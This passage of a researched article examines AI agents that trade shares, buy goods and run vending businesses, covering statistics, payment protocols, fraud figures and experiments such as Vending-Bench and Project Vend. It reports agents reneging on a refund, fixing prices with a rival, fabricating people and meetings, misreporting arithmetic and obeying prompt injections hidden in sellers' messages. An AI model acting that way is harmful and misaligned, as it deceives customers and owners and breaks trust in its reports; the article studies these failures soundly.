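StockBench uses four months of 2025 for this reason, but the protection is temporary. A model released in late 2026 was probably trained on text about the spring of 2025, so its score on the same test would not be comparable with earlier models' scores.

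The same problem affects customers who test a strategy before risking money. Moomoo and Composer, a similar product from the US finance company SoFi, both let agents test strategies on historical prices. A rule that a language model proposes today may score well on the past five years only because the model was trained on text about what worked in those years. Composer also offers more than 2,000 strategies written by its users. If none had any merit and each had an even chance of beating the market in a given year, about 62 would still have beaten it five years in a row.

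### Skill and luck

Live tests avoid this problem, but they take too long to separate skill from luck. Suppose an excellent agent beats the market by an average of 10 percentage points a year, and luck gives its yearly result a standard deviation of 20 points. After *T* years, its expected lead has grown in proportion to time, to 10*T* points, while the standard deviation due to luck has grown with the square root of time, to 20√*T* points.

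After 17 days, the expected lead is about half a point and the typical effect of luck is more than four points, so even this excellent agent would have a 46% chance of being behind the market. A common minimum for taking a result seriously is a lead twice as large as the effect of luck. With *T* in years, that requires 10*T* = 40√*T*, which gives 16 years.

Companies replace their models within months, so a model's returns alone may never show whether it can trade well. Researchers can learn faster by testing thousands of separate predictions, as Lopez-Lira and Tang did, although accurate predictions don't guarantee profitable trades.

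Trading with borrowed money makes luck matter even more. If an account in the first Alpha Arena contest typically moved by 8% a day, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points over 17 days. The six results had a standard deviation of about 34, so their ranking is almost no evidence of which model trades best. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the average loss of 28%, though the six accounts traded the same few coins at the same time, so their results were not independent.

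### What customers report

Some customers say their agents have done very well. Lang's article says Edsman's team is outperforming most of the accounts he runs himself. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor and content creator, told her he had turned $3,000 into $8,000 in a few months. His agent looks for large, aggressive options trades that probably come from professional investors, scores them and copies the best.

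Ahrens also said that one trade, in two options contracts on the chip maker Micron, earned more than 500%. If those contracts had cost $1,000, that trade would account for his whole $5,000 profit. An options strategy can produce a few gains like this and many total losses, so results from a few months may include the gains but not the losses.

These stories can mislead even if neither man is exaggerating. If each of 150,000 accounts had a one-in-a-thousand chance of more than doubling by luck alone, about 150 customers could truthfully report that success. Those customers are more likely to talk to a reporter than people who lost $400 and closed their accounts. Realtid's *Nu kommer framtidens börshandel*, a Swedish summary of a CNBC report, mentions investors whose automated strategies did poorly, but it's hard to say how common they are.

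Customers can also mistake luck for skill when they pit several agents against one another, as The Information reports some do. If five agents each have an independent 50% chance of beating the market this quarter, there is a 97% chance that at least one will, and its owner may then give it more money.

Edsman compares against his own trading, which may do worse than an index fund. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean found that the US households that traded most in the early 1990s earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. High commissions caused much of that gap, and many brokers no longer charge commissions on shares. But a buyer still usually pays slightly more than a seller receives. If that difference is 0.02% and an agent replaces its whole portfolio every trading day, the agent loses about 5% a year to trading costs.

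Running the agent costs money too. If it checks the market every five minutes during trading hours and uses 5,000 tokens each time, it uses 390,000 tokens a day. At $2 per million tokens, that costs about $197 a year, or 6.6% of a $3,000 account. One of the data services Robinhood offers for its agents costs $30 a month, or another 12% of the account each year. An agent with both expenses would have to beat the market by almost 19 percentage points a year just to match an index fund. On a $100,000 account, it would need to beat the market by only about half a point, so an agent with average returns does the most harm to small accounts.

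Angel Gutierrez, a full-time options trader, calls his agent a version of himself "with no emotions". Even without better forecasts, an agent that follows a sensible plan could well help somebody who tends to sell in a panic, but a monthly automatic purchase of an index fund would do the same for less money.

### FINRA's warnings

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without a person's approval, or go beyond what the user intended and had the authority to allow. It also warned that agents' multi-step reasoning can make a decision hard to trace, and that a general-purpose agent may know too little about finance. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* says that FINRA treats agents as a new area of risk.

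FINRA wrote this for brokers, mainly about agents that the firms themselves use. It suggests that firms consider where a person should be involved, track what agents do and restrict what they can do. At Robinhood, the agent often belongs to the customer, who has to do much of this supervision. Robinhood warns that the agents' strategies can "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

Brokers reply that they have limited the harm an agent can do. A separate account caps the amount an agent can lose, and a customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. Robinhood's support staff can also compare the customer's instructions with what the agent did, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. That comparison should help when an agent has plainly violated its instructions, but it won't settle much if the instruction was to "be aggressive" and the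 model interpreted this differently from the customer.

### If many agents make the same trade

FINRA has also warned that many agents trained on the same information might reach the same conclusion at the same time, The News International reports. Irene Aldridge, a former quantitative trader who now studies AI and financial markets, has a similar worry about agents that all search the same public data. In August 2007, several funds with similar computer models rushed to sell at once and made one another's losses worse.

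In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, researchers asked AI models for an investment strategy. The models recommended concentrated portfolios and favored highly valued companies that were often in the news. These portfolios did not seem to do better than passive benchmarks.

Robinhood's product could add to the similarity. In the demonstration Roberts saw, customers could choose from only three models. The cheapest, GPT-6 Luna, is free until the end of the year, so many people will presumably use it. Agents that read social media may also react together to a false post, which gives people an incentive to write one.

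But models given the same data don't always trade alike. In Alpha Arena, the best and worst returns among the six models were 85 percentage points apart, and LiveTradeBench found that models had distinct investing styles. Owners also give their agents different instructions, so one agent may buy whenever a share falls by 2% while another sells.

Agents at retail brokers are also still too few to move the whole market. If all 150,000 Robinhood customers with agentic accounts bought $1,000 of the same share on one day, they would spend $150 million. That is about 1% of the $14.8 billion of shares that Robinhood (2026) reported its customers traded on an average day in October. Buyers and sellers of a very large company's shares would hardly notice. But if $2 million of a small company's shares normally trade each day, the same orders would be 75 times the usual volume.

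The brokers' safeguards do little about this, because each of those orders could be within its owner's limits. Requiring customers to approve orders might help if they hesitated, but they might be reading the same news as their agents and approve the same trades. The trading firms that buy and sell with Robinhood's customers have a reason to watch for such patterns. The Information notes that agents' orders could be worth more to these firms if the agents are easy to predict, and less if they react to news faster than people do. What the firms pay Robinhood for agents' orders may eventually be better evidence of how well agents trade than their owners' claims.

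## How do agents buy goods, and how much do they buy?

Buying goods from a shop is harder for an agent than buying shares through a broker. A broker's customer has already opened an account and put money in it, and every order has the same few fields. Each shop has its own checkout, may know nothing about the agent, and has good reason to distrust software that submits a card number. Agents still bought goods from many online shops in the Black Friday week of 2026, but they made well under 1% of the purchases at the retailers that Accertify, a fraud-prevention company, examined.

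### One purchase from request to receipt

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT to find a four-person tent for $250 or less. ChatGPT can buy it through the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), a set of standard messages between agents and shops that OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published in September 2025. Shops that use ACP give OpenAI a file listing their products, prices and stock. ChatGPT compares the tents in these files with her request and shows her a few, and she chooses one at $229.

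The harness then requests a checkout session from the shop's server for that tent and her address. The server returns the delivery options and a total of $247, including $18 of tax. The shop's software calculates these amounts, so the model can't get the tax wrong.

Once she confirms the order, the agent has to show that it may spend her money. It sends the shop a payment token in place of her card number. A payment company issues the token, which works only at this shop, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The shop runs its usual fraud checks, charges the token and sends back an order number, which ChatGPT displays. The shop is still the seller, so if the tent leaks, she returns it to the shop, not to OpenAI.

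Google published its equivalent, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), in January 2026 with Shopify and several large retailers. A shop posts a file listing what its system can do, such as apply a discount or track an order, and which payment methods it takes. The agent reads the file at a standard web address and uses whatever both sides support. OpenAI has since added a ChatGPT wallet that pays through retailers' own checkouts, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026).

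Most agents use neither protocol. They open the shop's website in a browser, put the tent in the cart, fill in the forms and pay, as a person would. This works at shops that haven't prepared for agents, but a login page or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out) can stop the agent, and some shops block agents deliberately.

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of live figures from another fraud-prevention company, shows a rapid shift towards browsing agents. In the week of 7 September, 15% of agent orders on Forter's network went through shops' own pages, and the rest went through protocols. By the week of 23 November, the pages' share was 80%. Total agent orders grew about sixteenfold between the start of September and the end of November. If the split at the start of September was also 15% to 85%, orders through pages grew about 85-fold, while orders through protocols nearly quadrupled.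 Much of the change came from Meta's Muse, which browses shops' pages and which Forter first detected in the week of 21 September.

To an online shop, a browsing agent looks much like the bots that buy up concert tickets or test stolen cards. Two newer systems, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and the Cloudflare-supported Web Bot Auth, let an agent attach a digital signature to each request so that the shop can check which company's agent sent it. The signature doesn't prove that a customer wanted the purchase.

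A protocol doesn't remove this problem either. Riskified, which also sells fraud prevention, tested OpenAI's first checkout inside ChatGPT and found that shops approved orders a good fraud system should have declined. According to The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways*, the orders lacked 34% of the data that fraud models typically use.

### Cards that work once and payments of a few cents

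A browsing agent usually needs a card number to type into the payment form. A digital wallet can have a card issuer create a single-use virtual card, whose number works for one purchase and is useless to anyone who steals it afterward. Duet pays this way through Stripe's Link wallet. Coin-Turk, a Turkish cryptocurrency news site, reports that Stripe also lets some US users give a shopping agent called Instinct a budget in USDC, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. When Instinct buys something, Link turns part of that budget into a single-use card, so the shop doesn't have to accept USDC.

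Sellers can also take USDC directly through x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in 2025. It is named after the response code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. When an agent requests something from a server, such as a weather forecast, the server replies with code 402, a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs an authorization for that amount, and the agent repeats its request with the authorization attached. The server, or a service working for it, checks the authorization, has the payment recorded on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and returns the forecast.

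An agent that pays by blockchain needs no account with the seller, and nobody has to type anything. The method also makes very small payments practical. A common US charge for an online card payment is 2.9% plus 30 cents, so a seller who charged 5 cents by card would lose about 25 cents on each sale. The drawback is that a blockchain payment is normally final, whereas a card company can reverse a disputed charge.

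### Buying while the user is away

The woman with the tent confirmed her order herself. To let an agent buy later, she has to consent in advance, in a form that a shop and a bank will accept from software. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also published in September 2025, records this consent in mandates.

A mandate is a document that records what the user has authorized and carries her digital signature. Her phone calculates the signature from the document's text and a secret key stored on the phone. Anyone with the matching public key can check that her phone signed exactly this text, and the check fails if the agent or a thief changes even one digit of the price.

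The first version of AP2 has three kinds of mandate. A Cart Mandate covers a purchase the user is present to approve. The shop signs the list of goods and the final price, which commits it to the offer, and then the user signs too. An Intent Mandate covers a purchase made while the user is absent, so the user signs conditions instead of a finished cart. A Payment Mandate goes to the card network and the bank, and shows that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

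Suppose that on 2 November a shopper signs an Intent Mandate for one refundable four-person tent at no more than $200, from any of three named shops, by the end of the month. A timer starts the agent twice a day, and in about fifty runs it finds nothing cheap enough. On Black Friday, one of the shops cuts a $229 tent to $189, tax included. The agent asks that shop for a signed cart and presents the mandate. The shop checks her signature, the expiry date and the conditions. Her bank sees that she isn't present and can approve the payment or contact her first. The shop can also insist that she confirm. If neither asks her, she learns of the purchase from the receipt.

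The mandate is a signed standing instruction. Like a Kasbah buying agent, it has a maximum price and a deadline. Kasbah's users had to trust one website, but a shop and a bank can both check a mandate even if they have never dealt with each other.

Ordinary code can compare $189 with a limit of $200, but it can't check whether a tent its maker describes as sleeping four has room for four adults. If the agent chose a child's play tent at $60, the signature would be valid and the price within the limit. Someone also has to record that the agent has used the mandate, or the agent could use it again to buy another tent.

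| Method | What the shop needs | What limits the agent | Can it pay while the user is away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mandate (AP2) | Software that checks mandates | The conditions the user signed | Yes, under an Intent Mandate |
| Shared checkout (ACP, UCP) | Support for the protocol | With ACP, a payment token for one shop, with a maximum amount and an expiry time | Not in ACP's original design, in which the user confirms each order; UCP can use AP2 mandates |
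| Single-use virtual card | Nothing beyond taking cards | The amount and the single use | Only if the wallet issues the card without asking |
| Stablecoin (x402) | A server that accepts x402 | The money in the wallet and any rules its owner has set | Yes |

People can combine these methods with cruder limits. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. According to Forter, 72% of agent orders are below $200, so even the highest cap would block more than a quarter of them.

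### Bought by an agent, or only influenced by AI

Software handles both checkout and payment in an agent-completed purchase. AI-influenced purchases are a far larger category, in which a person places the order after an AI tool has recommended or linked to the product or shop. Headlines about AI shopping often combine the two.

Some companies define influence more broadly still. Salesforce credited AI and agents with driving $67 billion of sales in Cyber Week 2025, the days around Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Its definition included customer-service chats and personalized product recommendations, so it could count a shopper who bought socks because a shop's website displayed them next to some shoes. Online shops had such recommendations long before ChatGPT. Klaviyo, which sells marketing software, found that customers placed an order within 24 hours of one in nine conversations with its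 customer-service agent. Some of those customers had probably decided to buy before they asked their question.

Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports a Salesforce forecast that AI would influence $75.8 billion, or 21%, of $357 billion in worldwide online sales in 2026, compared with about 20% of orders the year before. If agents had completed as much as 1% of the $357 billion, they would have bought $3.6 billion of goods, less than a twentieth of the influenced total. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that brands with AI shopping agents grew 69% faster than traditional retailers. Salesforce sells such agents and has made similar comparisons before, and companies that adopt new software early may have been growing faster anyway.

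### Black Friday week in 2026

The companies that published figures all sell something to online shops. Accertify and Forter sell fraud prevention, Stripe processes payments, Shopify provides the software behind many shops, and Adobe sells a product that monitors how brands appear in AI answers. Forter's figures are on its own site. Coin-Turk reports the figures from Accertify and Stripe, etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) reports Shopify's, and Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) reports Adobe's.

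| Company | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accertify | Purchases by agents | Present at 55% of the retailers examined, but well under 1% of all purchases |
| Forter | Orders that agents placed | 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season |
| Stripe | Spending by agents through Link | Up 95% on Black Friday from the Friday before |
| Shopify | Orders through AI channels | 6.6 times the 2025 level |
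| Adobe | Visits from links in AI tools | 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase |

Accertify's two numbers are consistent because a retailer with 100,000 orders counts toward the 55% even if only one order came from an agent. Greg Dukat, Accertify's chief executive, called adoption broad but shallow.

Forter's multiple is the most striking figure and the hardest to interpret, because the company gives no order counts. It says it approved $9.9 billion of purchases over the same days and that the average agent order was $218. If agents accounted for 1% of that money, they placed about 454,000 orders, up from about 2,300 in the earlier period. If they accounted for 0.1%, the earlier figure would be about 230.

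A multiple of such a small number can also change a lot in a day. Coin-Turk reports that Forter had earlier put the growth for Thanksgiving through Sunday at 115 times. If agents had placed the same number of orders on each day of the 2025 period, raising the multiple to 197 would have required 525 times that number on Cyber Monday. Monday may have been very busy, or Forter may have changed its comparison period. Either way, the multiple is a poor guide to how much agents buy.

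The average agent order was $218, more than twice the $98 that people spent when they bought directly. Almost three quarters of agent orders were below $200, but travel orders averaged $509 and raised the average. People may also use agents mainly for purchases that take some research, so the gap doesn't mean that agents lead people to spend more.

Agent purchases through Stripe's Link grew more slowly than US online spending as a whole. Adobe's figures show that US online spending rose from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion, or by about 245%, between the two Fridays Stripe compared. The analyst Eric Seufert called Stripe's growth weak for Black Friday. If Link users' other spending grew at the same rate as US online spending, the agents' share of their spending fell by more than 40%. People with many discounts to get through apparently did most of the buying themselves. But a third of those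 who shopped with an agent through Link on Black Friday were doing so for the first time.

Adobe and Shopify mostly measure how AI tools influence purchases. Adobe counts people who reach a shop by clicking a link in an AI tool, and those people usually do their own buying. They may buy more often because they have already compared products and chosen one. Adobe published the share of Cyber Monday revenue that came from paid search (31.5%), affiliates and partners (25.1%) and social media (4.5%), but not the share from AI. The analytics company Quantum Metric found the opposite pattern in the five days before Cyber Monday, when 3.01% of visits from AI tools ended in a purchase, compared with 3.82% of all visits. Adobe and Quantum Metric have different customers and may identify AI visits differently. PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage* describes a survey in which no merchant with its own site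 or app could consistently trace AI visits to completed sales, and 12% couldn't separate agents from people at all.

### 68 million payments worth $3.7 million

Coin-Turk also reports a figure from Allium, a company that sells blockchain data. In the third quarter of 2026, agents made 68.3 million payments on blockchains, which came to $3.7 million:

$3,700,000 ÷ 68,300,000 ≈ $0.054,

or a little over 5 cents each. That is about 740,000 payments a day, worth roughly $40,000 in total. The whole quarter's money would have paid for about 17,000 orders of the average size that Forter reported.

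The 68.3 million payments are some evidence that machines already do business with one another, but they total only $3.7 million, or about 5 cents each. At that size, few can have been for shipped goods. Payments this small suit data, computing or access to a web page, and one research task could involve hundreds of them. Some may also have been tests, which cost almost nothing to run in large numbers. Lincoln Murr, Coinbase's head of AI products, says the biggest obstacle to growth is that agents lack wallets with money in them.

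### A forecast with a misplaced "trillion"

As Digiday reports it, the research firm eMarketer forecasts that US purchases that agents complete from start to finish will reach $1.44 billion in 2026, $1.59 billion in 2027, $1.76 billion in 2028 and $2.17 trillion in 2030. The last figure would require a 1,200-fold increase in two years. "Trillion" could be a slip for "billion", since $2.17 billion would keep growth at about 11% a year.

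It is also possible that every figure should be in trillions and describes US online retail as a whole, not purchases by agents. US online retail was worth about $1.2 trillion in 2024, so $1.44 trillion is plausible for 2026, and growth of 11% a year would be ordinary. That rate would be strangely slow for a new kind of shopping that nearly every other source describes as multiplying. Only eMarketer's own table can show which reading is right, and until it is checked, the forecast isn't safe to use in either form.

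Other forecasts are more coherent but mostly reflect sellers' hopes. Merchants in the PYMNTS survey expected agents to complete 13% of digital sales within two years. McKinsey projects that agents could "orchestrate" up to $1 trillion of US retail revenue by 2030, but that could include many purchases that agents influence but don't complete.

### How well do agents choose?

Visa tested 22 models from 12 AI laboratories, according to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox*. The shopping agents failed in about 43% of runs, and in more than half of those failures they bought something that didn't match the customer's stated requirements. So more than a fifth of all runs ended with a wrong purchase, and at most about 73% of the purchases were right. By Horvitz's rule, that would be good enough to buy the printer ink if the shop gave refunds (a threshold of 50%), but not if the sale were final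 (92%). Visa sells payment services for agents, so it has an interest in showing that they need supervision, but it also has a reason to play down such results if it hopes for more agent payments.

Two experiments from 2025 studied how agents choose what to buy. *Magentic Marketplace*, by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, is a simulated market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, such as restaurants. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them for offers and paid for one. The researchers scored each purchase by how well it met the customer's needs, minus the price.

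The best models came close to the highest possible score when they were given a short list of suitable businesses. They did worse as the number of search results grew, although a longer list should have helped a careful shopper. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. If real agents shop this way, businesses will spend money on replying faster instead of improving what they sell.

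The researchers also let some businesses cheat, for instance by inventing awards or hiding commands in their messages (prompt injection). Under the strongest prompt injections, GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to the cheating businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. Since a strong model can resist, this problem may shrink as models improve, but strong and weak models alike tended to take the first offer.

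In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues built a mock shopping site and had models pick one product from a page. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure how much each affected the choice. The models generally preferred lower prices and better ratings. They also favored certain positions on the page, which differed between models. They were less likely to pick a product labeled "sponsored" and more likely to pick one the site endorsed. When a seller used another model to rewrite a product's description, the product's share of sales sometimes rose considerably.

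People have such habits too, and shops have long paid for the best place on a page. But people's habits vary, whereas one company's agents may all share the same ones. Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the seven days to 29 November. If Muse favored the first product in the second row, that place would quickly become valuable, and an update to the model could make it worthless again.

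Both experiments tested 2025 models in made-up shops, so their numbers probably don't apply to current agents. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents traded real belongings on behalf of the company's employees, but nobody has published a large trial in which people used what their agents bought and said whether they would have chosen it themselves.

### Would people let an agent pay?

In surveys, the share of consumers open to letting an agent buy for them ranges from 6% to 31%, depending partly on the question. Digiday reports that in a survey by Okta, which sells identity checks, 31% said they were very or rather likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first, and 41% said they would not do it at all. PYMNTS's *Holiday Retail's AI Test Starts With Who Gets to Hit Buy* reports that 24% would let an agent shop and buy for them. In Stripe and Thoughtworks' *Agentic commerce*,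 a survey of over 1,500 people in Australia and New Zealand, 22% would. Riskified found that 16% were comfortable with an agent spending their money autonomously, even with permission. Business News This Week's *AI Agents Boost Holiday Shopping Revenue* (2026), a reprinted Klaviyo release, reports that 6% were comfortable using an agent to complete a purchase.

Okta's survey got the most favorable answer, even though it described the riskiest arrangement, a purchase with no review. The surveys asked different people, which may explain the difference. People may also find it easier to say that they are "rather likely" to do something one day than that they are comfortable with it now.

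People's actual behavior is better evidence. A Salesforce survey of more than 2,500 consumers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia found that 31% had tried a personal AI agent, according to the Greek newspaper report *Salesforce* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026). Of those, 19% had used it at the payment stage, which is about 6% of everyone asked. Salesforce analyst Caila Schwartz gave a similar figure of about 8% in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. Coin-Turk credits Accertify with both the 8% figure and Salesforce's finding that 73% of consumers wouldn't yet trust an agent with their card details, but it has probably confused the two companies.

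Agents could make well under 1% of online purchases even if 8% of shoppers use them to buy something in a given year. If each of those shoppers buys one thing through an agent, and every shopper places 30 online orders a year, agents account for about 0.27% of orders.

People who use agents are often careful. In the Salesforce survey, 36% of them had a separate credit card for the agent, and only 9% gave it unlimited access to their financial information. Most consumers said they would give up on an assistant after two or three mistakes. If an agent bought the wrong thing in a fifth of its attempts, as in Visa's test, it would make its third mistake after about 15 purchases on average.

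### How many purchases began without a fresh request?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the purchases agents make without a prompt. Forter records which agent placed an order and how it checked out, but not what started the run. A shop receives the same order whether the customer typed a request a minute earlier, signed a mandate three weeks earlier, or left an assistant to detect when coffee was running low.

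The closest evidence is a survey of consumer interest. In late 2025, PYMNTS asked 2,299 US adults about assistants that work continuously, notice a need before the user mentions it, and then buy or pay. Most were at least somewhat interested, according to PYMNTS's *From Assistive to Agentic AI*, but people often show interest in products they never use. On its November earnings call, Shopify said the third quarter was the first in which it saw shoppers experimenting with "delegated purchasing through personal agents". That phrase covers purchases made on a typed request as well as those made under a standing instruction.

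Any count of agent purchases would have to record separately what started each purchase and who approved it. If Duet notices that its user needs a birthday present, finds one and asks her to approve the payment, she consents to a purchase she didn't request. Under the mandate for the tent, she asked for the tent herself but did not approve the purchase on the day it was made. A count of all self-starting purchases would also include older services. Amazon has sent subscribers regular deliveries of household goods for well over a decade, and some printers order their own ink. Such orders may well outnumber those of language-model agents, though the customer chose the product in advance.

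Agent orders are well under 1% of the total at Accertify's retailers, and purchases that language-model agents begin by themselves can only be a fraction of those. Meta, OpenAI and the other companies that run the agents could give the actual figure, because their software has to record whether a message or a timer started each run. If AP2 comes into wide use, banks could eventually supply part of the figure too, because its Payment Mandates show whether the user was present.

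## Can an agent run a business?

Running a shop tests an agent on much more than a single purchase does, because the agent has to buy, price, sell and keep track of stock for months. Since early 2025, agents have run vending machines, first in a simulation and then in real offices. In spring 2026, they also began running a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The office machines went from losing money to making it in most weeks, with a lot of human help. The San Francisco shop had gone through $40,000 of its $100,000 by September.

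### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs is a San Francisco company that tests how well AI systems run organizations. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, introduced their first such test in *Vending-Bench* (2025). An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine with 12 slots. It can search the web for wholesalers, email them orders, check its stock and balance, and keep notes. A second agent stands in for the person who would fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, based on real information about each company.

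A formula simulates the customers. Each product has a reference price, a normal number of daily sales and a measure of how much price changes affect demand. The program then adjusts sales for the weather, the day and the variety of products on offer. Suppose a drink that costs the agent $1.20 normally sells 10 a day at $2, and each 1% added to the price cuts sales by 1.5%. At $2.40 it sells 7 a day, and the daily profit rises from $8 to $8.40.

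No person prompts the agent during a run. Each tool it uses moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours, and every morning the harness reports the latest sales and any new mail. If the model replies without using a tool, the harness sends a stored message telling it to continue. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which counts unsold stock at its wholesale price.

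Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $907 for o3-mini and $335 for GPT-4o. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. Results varied widely between runs, and Claude sold nothing in its worst one. The averages also overstate how well the agents did. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more than $500 in cash, and in the run with the highest net worth, Claude kept ordering goods that it already had in storage.

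Most failures began with a small misunderstanding. When a wholesaler's email gave a delivery date, the agent assumed the goods were there on the morning of that date, although they might arrive later in the day. The second agent then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. A person would have tried again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving the account, and wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, checked its stock only once, before the goods arrived, and accused the wholesaler of keeping its money. It threatened legal action, at first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's.

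These failures don't seem to come from a shortage of memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it kept selling for an average of 51 days after reaching that limit. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory. Removing the daily fee didn't increase GPT-4o mini's sales either. With no fee to pay, the agent sometimes repeatedly waited for the next day.

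### What a simulated profit is worth

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a full simulated year and adds late deliveries, refund requests and suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. The score is now the final account balance, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2.

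In the August test reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. It was competing with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on the same simulated street, so its score isn't directly comparable with those of agents that had no competitors. Newer models haven't always done better. In Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), Opus 4.8 was well behind Opus 4.7.

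Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, so Opus 5 finished with less than a fifth of that. Andon Labs calculated the estimate from $206 a day for 302 days rather than taking it from a real person's score.

A high score shows that an agent can keep a simple business going for a simulated year without the kind of collapse that ended many early runs. It is weaker evidence that the same agent would make money in a real shop, because the simulated customers follow a formula, while real ones may shoplift or argue at length on Slack for a discount.

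Some of the simulated profit also came from conduct that could cost a real business a lot. Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then didn't pay, reasoning that "every dollar matters". It also fixed the price of bottled water with a rival, which would be illegal in most countries. In the August test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs has encouraged such conduct by telling agents to do "whatever it takes" to maximize their balance. It judged Opus 4.8 better behaved than several earlier Claude models, and that behavior may be one reason for Opus 4.8's lower score.

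The original score also left out the cost of running the model. A run used about 25 million tokens, which would cost $50 at $2 per million. That is little compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average gain of $1,718, but about an eighth of o3-mini's gain.

A final balance also reveals little about why an agent succeeded, as *AutoVend* (2026) points out. That paper measures an agent's work at individual vending sites. Other researchers have built simulated supermarkets and online stores, and some trace each gain or loss to the action that caused it.

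### Anthropic's office shop

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with real snacks. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small fridge in the company's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its instructions in *Project Vend*. Under them, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

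Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' employees restocked the fridge and posed as the wholesaler to Claudius, whose email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, and it refused to order dangerous items. It still lost money, but Anthropic published only a chart of the losses, without a total. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, although the six cans cost $15 online. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where staff could get the same drink free. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

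The biggest single loss came from tungsten cubes. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. For example, an item that costs $2 and sells for $2.50 earns 50 cents at full price but loses 12.5 cents with the discount. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius said it would stop issuing discount codes, but it resumed within days.

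On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with someone at Andon Labs called Sarah, who did not exist, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It went back to normal after making up a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained its behaviour as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

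Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but also that better tools and instructions could probably fix many of the mistakes.

### The same shop with better tools

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes the next attempt, in which newer models ran the shop, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, look up prices in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering anything. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. By the end, it had few loss-making weeks, although Anthropic again published a chart without a total.

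One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow a procedure. When someone asked for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time before it answered. Customers got higher prices and longer waits, but Claudius's promises were more realistic.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash tripled the refunds and doubled the store credits, and a refund on a $20 hat costs the shop more than a discount does. Cash turned down over a hundred requests to go easy on customers and approved about eight times as many. Its arithmetic was also unreliable. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 toward a $15,000 target and said $12,287.25 remained, which is $63.55 too little. On some nights the two agents exchanged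 messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

Cash was in effect an approval step, but it ran on the same model as the agent it supervised and made many of the same mistakes. A third agent, Clothius, was more useful because it had its own job, designing and ordering custom T-shirts and other merchandise. Many of these items sold at a decent profit. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs had bought.

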